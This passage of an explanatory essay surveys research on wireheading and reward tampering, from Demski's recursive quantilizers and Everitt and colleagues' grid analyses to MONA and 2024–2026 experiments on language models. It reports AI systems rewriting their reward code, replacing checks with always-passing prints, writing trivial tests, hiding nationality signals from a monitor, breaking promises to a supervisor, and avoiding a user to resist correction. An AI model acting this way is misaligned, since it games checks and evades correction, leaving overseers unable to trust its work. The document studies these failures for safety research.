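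Demski wants an AI system to learn in the same way, treating every piece of feedback as possibly wrong and accepting feedback on how it reaches its answers as well as on the answers themselves. He argues that feedback on answers alone can't eliminate wireheading or manipulation, but that people can point to examples of the wrong kind of reasoning.

Ordinary Bayesian learning generalizes badly from such feedback. Suppose a learner gives weight 0.2 to a hypothesis that recommends manipulating people, 0.2 to a close variant, and 0.6 to everything else. If people rule out the first, the remaining weights grow in proportion, so the variant rises to 0.25. The designers could add an overseer that learns which hypotheses are bad, but that overseer would have no oversight of its own.

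In Demski's first model, each candidate is a bundle containing an answer to the task, a scoring rule, a trusted distribution and a value for q. The system draws three bundles, takes the scoring rule from one, the distribution from another and q from the third, and quantilizes with them to get a new bundle. It repeats this until another round would not change the distribution of bundles. The process can settle on many different distributions, some of them "crazy", so people have to steer it by choosing the distribution it starts from.

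Demski himself found two serious faults in the model. It uses a fixed rule to turn feedback into updates, so a system that gets better at interpreting people can't use that skill when it updates. The starting distribution may also contain malicious bundles, which could select harmless-looking but dangerous successors and then disappear. Feedback on the final bundles would not reach the original malicious ones.

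In the comments, John Wentworth suggested another approach, in which an AI would treat feedback as a message that someone chose in order to be understood, like a clue in the word game Codenames. A player who hears the clue "blue" might think of sky and water, but her partner would probably have said "weather" for those, so sky and sapphire are more likely. Demski agreed that his model didn't treat feedback this way, but worried that the designers would have to build in a particular theory of communication that the system could never improve on. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism.

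### Literal first, interpreted later

Demski's second model, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), replaces the bundles with *question-answering systems*. Users can ask such a system their actual questions, and can also ask it for a trusted distribution over question-answering systems or a rule for scoring them.

People supply the first distribution and the first scoring rule. The rule can be crude. For instance, it might count explicit ratings and ignore everything else people say. Quantilizing with these produces a new distribution over question-answering systems. The procedure then draws two systems independently and asks one for a scoring rule and the other for a trusted distribution, so no system scores itself. It quantilizes again with these and repeats the process until another round adds nothing.

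This arrangement is meant to let people always correct the AI, while also letting the AI work out when they didn't mean what they literally said. It might learn that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". The two aims conflict because an AI that is free to reinterpret everything can explain away any correction.

Demski proposes taking all feedback literally in the first round and letting later rounds interpret it. If people see a system flattering them, they give it a bad rating, and the first round then rules out systems that flatter. They can also give bad ratings to systems that fail to penalize flattery by other systems. Later rounds interpret the same feedback with more understanding, but they start from systems that passed the literal test.

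This works only if all the feedback exists before the first round. In practice, people will want to examine intermediate versions and add feedback, and by then a system may be so confident in its own interpretation that it ignores the additions. Demski suggests restarting the training from scratch whenever new feedback arrives, at least early on. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, suspected that the first few pieces of feedback might still lock in a bad interpretation of the rest. Demski replied that after a restart every piece counts in the first round. The discussion ended there because Shah thought they must be picturing the procedure differently.

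To reduce the compute the procedure needs, Demski alternates quantilizing with training a less compute-intensive model to approximate the result. He takes this from Christiano's *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers questions with a model's help and the model then learns to imitate the improved answers. Christiano keeps a human in charge of every step, but Demski wants people to be able to point out flaws in human deliberation as well, and he wants the system to improve on it.

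### What repetition does to the bound

Demski ends *Recursive Quantilizers II* by doubting that quantilizers are the right starting point. The risk bound c/q covers only a single round. If each round's trusted distribution is as dangerous as the previous round's output, the bound after n rounds is c/qⁿ. With c at one in a million and q at 1%, the bound is 1 in 10,000 after the first round, 1 in 100 after the second, and 1 after the third, at which point it no longer limits the risk. One commenter compared this with evolution, where organisms can change only so much in one generation but there is little limit to how much they can change over many.

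The bound might survive if each round also improved the scoring rules and distributions for the next, so that later systems could detect dangers that earlier ones could only avoid by holding back. The risk added would then shrink each round, and the total could stay small. In a comment, Demski tentatively suggests that each new system should have to halve the chance of catastrophe. If the first round adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later round adds half as much as the last, the total stays below 2 in 10,000.

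But if q stays at 1%, the second round's trusted distribution must have a risk of only 1 in 2 million for that round to add just 1 in 20,000. The first round guarantees only that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Better judgment would have to reduce it by a further factor of 200, and Demski says it isn't clear how to argue that it would. The earlier systems also have to estimate the risk of the later ones, and a single bad estimate could be catastrophic.

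His other objection is that random choices can make values drift. If one draw yields a poor scoring rule, the next round selects a poor system, which then proposes the rule or the distribution for a later round. The error goes uncorrected unless the systems are already good enough to fix it.

Competent systems with the right values may also be much rarer than competent systems with other values. If the former make up one in a billion of the trusted distribution and the latter ten in a billion, q has to be about one in a billion to single out the good ones, which makes c/q at least 10. Most of the safety would then have to come from the trusted distribution, although the procedure was supposed to spare people from having to know a good distribution.

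Demski proposes sampling only small changes to an existing system, so that catastrophe has to be rare only among systems close to one that is already aligned. "Small" is hard to define, because a system might differ from its predecessor in one answer, and that answer could be a scoring rule that favours successors with reversed values. A safe measure of distance would have to compare the systems' proposals and the proposals of the systems they select, and each such check makes sampling harder.

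### Replies and later work

Shah also doubted that people can, or need to, give good feedback at arbitrarily high levels. He would accept a method that works well beyond human ability if people can repair it when it stops working. For example, an AI could use a safe default in any situation not on an approved list, and people could extend the list over time. Demski answered that his system must be *able* to use feedback at any level but need not receive it at every level, because some advice, such as how to reason about probabilities, applies to all of them.

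If people could not handle more than five levels, Demski would want the system to reason as if it had the feedback they would give with better working memory. He admits that a system could just as consistently extrapolate people's ineptitude to the higher levels. The labelling hypothesis poses a similar problem.

Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman (2021), reviewing *Learning Normativity*, were not satisfied with any of its ways of stopping the regress. If one principle, such as Occam's razor, serves every level, something must still give feedback on how the system applies it. If a system judges itself, the outcome depends heavily on where it starts, and different systems may reach different conclusions. The reviewers did not count this against a research agenda and thought the problems were worth pursuing.

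Demski restated his reasons in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021). In the comments he described the technical obstacle as circular, because how far the system trusts a hypothesis can depend on what that hypothesis implies about which hypotheses to trust. It is unclear how to update such beliefs on new evidence. When a reader guessed that a couple of people working part-time could solve this in a few years, Demski agreed that it need not be a multi-year obstacle.

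He later collected this work in a sequence called *Pointing at Normativity*, but quantilizers do not appear in any of its later titles. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) includes Demski's model among approaches that AI safety researchers have considered little or not at all.

In 2024 Demski returned to the underlying aim in a short post about "complete feedback", which lets trainers make any change to a system, including to its hypotheses. A reinforcement learner receives only partial feedback, so its trainers can never rule out the hypothesis that whatever they will reward is good. With complete feedback, they can reject that hypothesis directly. Demski considers complete feedback necessary for safety in some sense but far from sufficient, since the trainers still have to notice manipulative hypotheses and teach the system which feedback is legitimate.

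He left open what such a system can be guaranteed to learn, which is close to the question he had thought tractable in 2021. A commenter added that if training keeps pushing a system towards accurate predictions, and people edit it in a way that makes its predictions worse, further training may bypass the edit. The labelling hypothesis would therefore be hard to remove, since it predicts people's labels better than the concept they intended does.

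## Formal results, objections and experiments, 2019 to 2026

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first version 2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyze mathematically the two problems that Demski's essay compares. They divide the process that produces an agent's reward into a reward function, usually a computer program, and the information about the world that this program receives. *Reward function tampering* is rewriting the program, the problem that Dewey's design addresses. *Input tampering* is feeding the program false information, for example by playing a video of a finished bridge to the camera, and it corresponds to Demski's problem of environmental goals.

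The categories used by Everitt and colleagues do not exactly match Demski's. Many reward functions learn from human feedback, and Everitt and colleagues count interference with that feedback as tampering with the function. They therefore put manipulating a human trainer, which belongs to Demski's hard problem of wireheading, in the same class as editing the function's code.

### Rocks and diamonds

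Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. The reward at each step is

R = θ_d · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r · (rocks in the goal area)

where θ_d and θ_r are each either 1 or −1. The agent can flip these numbers by stepping on two special tiles. At the start they have the wrong values, so that rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them.

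An ordinary reward maximizer sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything. It maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future states Sₜ, where Θₜ is the reward function in place at step t, so it gains by changing the later functions. A *current-RF agent* plans as Dewey proposed. At step k, it maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), using the current function Θₖ to evaluate all future states.

But the agent chooses again at each step, using whatever function it has at the time, so its plans can contradict one another. If the user corrects the function halfway through, the agent may spend the first half pushing rocks in and the second half pushing them out. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's attitude to correction depends on whether it takes into account that its function may change.

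An agent that does so foresees that it will stop collecting rocks once it has met the user. By its present function that is a loss, so it keeps away from the user. The alternative is an agent that plans as if it would follow its present function for ever. It has no reason to avoid the user, passes by on its way, and then collects diamonds. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks:

| Agent | Ends up in the goal area | Reward the agent receives | Score by the user's rule |
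|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Current-RF agent that foresees changes | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current-RF agent that ignores changes | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

The only agent that does what the user wants receives the least reward. It also has a weakness, which is that it won't protect its reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice of agent to designers, who must decide whether they are more worried about accidental damage or resistance to correction.

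The proofs use *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that variable, to a reward it is maximizing. For the agent that ignores changes, no such path runs through the future reward function. The method can rule out an incentive, but finding a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

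The results also depend on assumptions that may fail. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent that could win allies by showing them a cooperative reward function would have a reason to edit its own. The function must score states of the world, not the future reward function. For the agent that foresees changes, the function must also carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might edit it just to see how the user reacts.

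Another design treats the user's intended function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. This agent goes to the user as soon as it can if it knows the user is trustworthy. It has no incentive to influence the evidence except to make it more informative, but that could include interrogating the user by force. The designers also have to specify how the user's behaviour depends on what the user wants, which brings back the hard problem.

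### Rewards based on beliefs

In a second version of the grid, the reward depends on what the agent sees, and it sees only four squares at a time. The agent can visit a certain tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The reward maximizer fills its view with fakes and walks to the goal area. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's proposal and compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, since the agent can know that the diamonds it added are fake.

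An agent's beliefs need some internal code, however, and that code can change. One world model might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function fitted to the first code would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may resist changes to its world model, while one that ignores future changes has no incentive to influence the model. Demski suggests relearning the goal classifier for each new model, which would fix the mismatch itself.

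According to the theorem, an agent of the right kind will not corrupt its own beliefs to get reward. This solves input tampering only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent can sometimes observe whether it has done the task. The theorem does not rule out a reward function that misinterprets them, such as a classifier that has learned "what people labelled as a bridge".

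Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the first half of the theory on a similar grid in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The reward was correct at the start, but there were more rocks than diamonds, and the agent could push a word that changed which of them counted. A standard learner soon found that it could get more reward by tampering. The current-RF agent left the word alone, received less reward and did much better at collecting diamonds. It learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it would deliver, and used the current rule to choose which to maximize. It could do this because it had access to the rule as well as to the rewards, but in the hard problem there is no such rule.

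### Whether reward becomes the goal

Everitt and colleagues use "RL agent" for any agent that optimizes a reward signal. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training with reward does not normally produce such an agent, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment concern trash and bins, so the reward strengthens those. If the robot cares about tidying and later works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, so it has no reason to do so.

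Turner also rejects the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that want it. If an agent is rewarded exactly when trash lands in the bin, training selects for putting trash in bins just as strongly as for high reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

He limits the claim to methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without a model for planning, and it doesn't cover AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by construction. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it, because an agent that presses it by chance early on may pick up the habit. He grants that a broad mix of training tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since every task would reinforce them. He also acknowledges that he has not analysed systems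 that start out as language models.

A critic raised the same objection in the comments under Demski's 2017 post, writing that both problems of wireheading rest on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning and that skilful training on human feedback would be enough. Demski partly agreed. Dewey had written that reinforcement learners maximize expected reward "by definition", and Demski accepted that this is a false explanation of why wireheading is a concern. He argued instead that wireheading is a concern because feedback cannot discourage it. A model that correctly represents the process that gives out rewards will predict them at least as well as any other model, so no reward or penalty can favour another model over it.

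The critic answered that the timing of rewards matters. If an agent comes to care about diamonds before it knows anything about its training, there may be almost no reward-seeking for later updates to strengthen. The critic also doubted that such agents weigh hypotheses about where reward comes from, because reward shapes dispositions to act. Demski disagreed, with low confidence. He suspected that deep networks in effect contain all the hypotheses from the beginning, so the order of the evidence makes little difference, though he thought this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. The critic then imagined an agent that cares about diamonds, learns about its training and immediately sets its own learning rate to zero, so that no later update could make it care about reward.

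Demski's claim about what feedback can distinguish is well supported, for the same reasons that the labelling hypothesis is hard to rule out. But it doesn't show that reward-seeking arises in the first place. The argument from order is most convincing for an agent that starts with no knowledge and encounters diamonds long before the idea of a programmer. It is weaker for language models, which have usually been trained on a good deal of text about graders and reward hacking before they receive their first reward.

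### Pride in honesty

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, returned to the 2018 essay in March 2026. He has never believed Christiano's training methods would work very well, but he thinks people who take pride in their honesty are already a working example of approval direction.

Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who admires Hugh, a man who loves honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval very much and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. An agent that plans for later approval would do this. But Alex imagines Hugh's reaction while still considering the plan, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when they think of themselves as someone their idols would admire. The imagined Hugh thus plays the role in Alex's planning that Christiano gave to the overseer.

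If Byrnes is right about the psychology, approval direction is compatible with general intelligence. It isn't fully reliable even in people, and he remarks that Alex might go ahead with the deception anyway. He also leaves open both difficulties Demski named in 2018. A person considers millions of plans a year, so no human could inspect an AI's plans individually, and the plans would also be expressed in terms of the AI's own world model. A learned stand-in has to judge them, and its judgments may differ from the real overseer's. The stand-in is also limited by what the overseer knows. If the AI is inventing nanotechnology and has to decide whether to explore a previously unknown physical effect, today's overseer has no basis for an opinion. One reader pointed out that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, there may be no feedback to correct it. Byrnes writes that he does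 not know whether the human example leads to a safe design.

### Experiments on trained models

People use "reward hacking" to mean several things. A model may exploit a flawed test, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. It may tamper with the process that computes its reward, for example by rewriting the test. It may also value reward for its own sake. Either of the first two behaviors can be a habit picked up in training, so neither is enough to show that the model values reward itself.

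Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea of approval direction into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come later. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action a in state s only with

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, which the overseer gives without seeing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

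In one of their tasks, an agent gets 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can score with both. The agent loses 0.01 points per step, so the second point makes up for up to 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not. Even with very noisy estimates from the overseer, the researchers could find a planning horizon at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera.

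Blocking the camera is tampering with a sensor. However, the experiment provides little evidence about what trained agents value, because the researchers computed the agent's behaviour by value iteration. That method is guaranteed to find the reward-maximizing policy, and Turner excludes it from his argument.

They also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks. In the first, it wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them but failed better tests. It was exploiting flawed tests, although it had written them itself. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on the better ones.

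In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch it. MONA prevented this unless the approval depended on outcomes. The hidden signals returned when the researchers let a frozen model finish the task and used the result as approval.

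Approval therefore has to reflect what the overseer thinks of an action in advance, which limits the agent to strategies whose value the overseer can recognize. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. They doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's "move 37", a winning move in Go that baffled experts. In 2025 they did not recommend the method for existing systems.

Language models can tamper with their reward as well. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that became increasingly easy to game. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the models then rewrote their own reward function in a setting new to them. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated it. The review's main reservation is that such a curriculum may never arise naturally.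 *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a simpler setup, in which a model allowed to edit the code that scores it replaces the checks with print statements that always pass.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of some older safety tests. In one, the agent receives reward for tomatoes that look watered, and a certain tile makes all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini received an average reward of 13.26, but would have received 3.41 if only the tomatoes it had really watered counted. This is consistent with input tampering, but the prompt described neither the goal nor the reward, so the model's motive is unclear. In another test, of whether an agent avoids being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it walked straight onto the tile that could stop it. Its behaviour was misleading, since its reasoning showed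 that it had mistaken the tile for an object to pick up.

### Following the grader

A model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is to satisfy its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards helping. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) separated the two by changing what models believe about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of what the grader supposedly rewards, the more the model follows the grader.

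The documents have to show the grader and someone else wanting different things. In early trials that described only one authority's preference, models treated it as a clue to what others wanted. The method resembles the use of invented worlds in Demski's third proposal.

Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise:

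| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the difference came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

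Training a model to exploit flawed tests made it shift further towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour in other situations.

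These results pose a problem for Turner's view that wireheading was never likely without a specific story about how training would produce it. They fit better with his concession about broad training, since very different tasks have a grader in common. But a model might seek the grader's approval only as a means, for instance to avoid modification, rather than value reward for itself. Højmark and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish the two.

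Some evidence comes from the internal activity of newer models. Højmark and colleagues report that in Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of this activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader. This changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.
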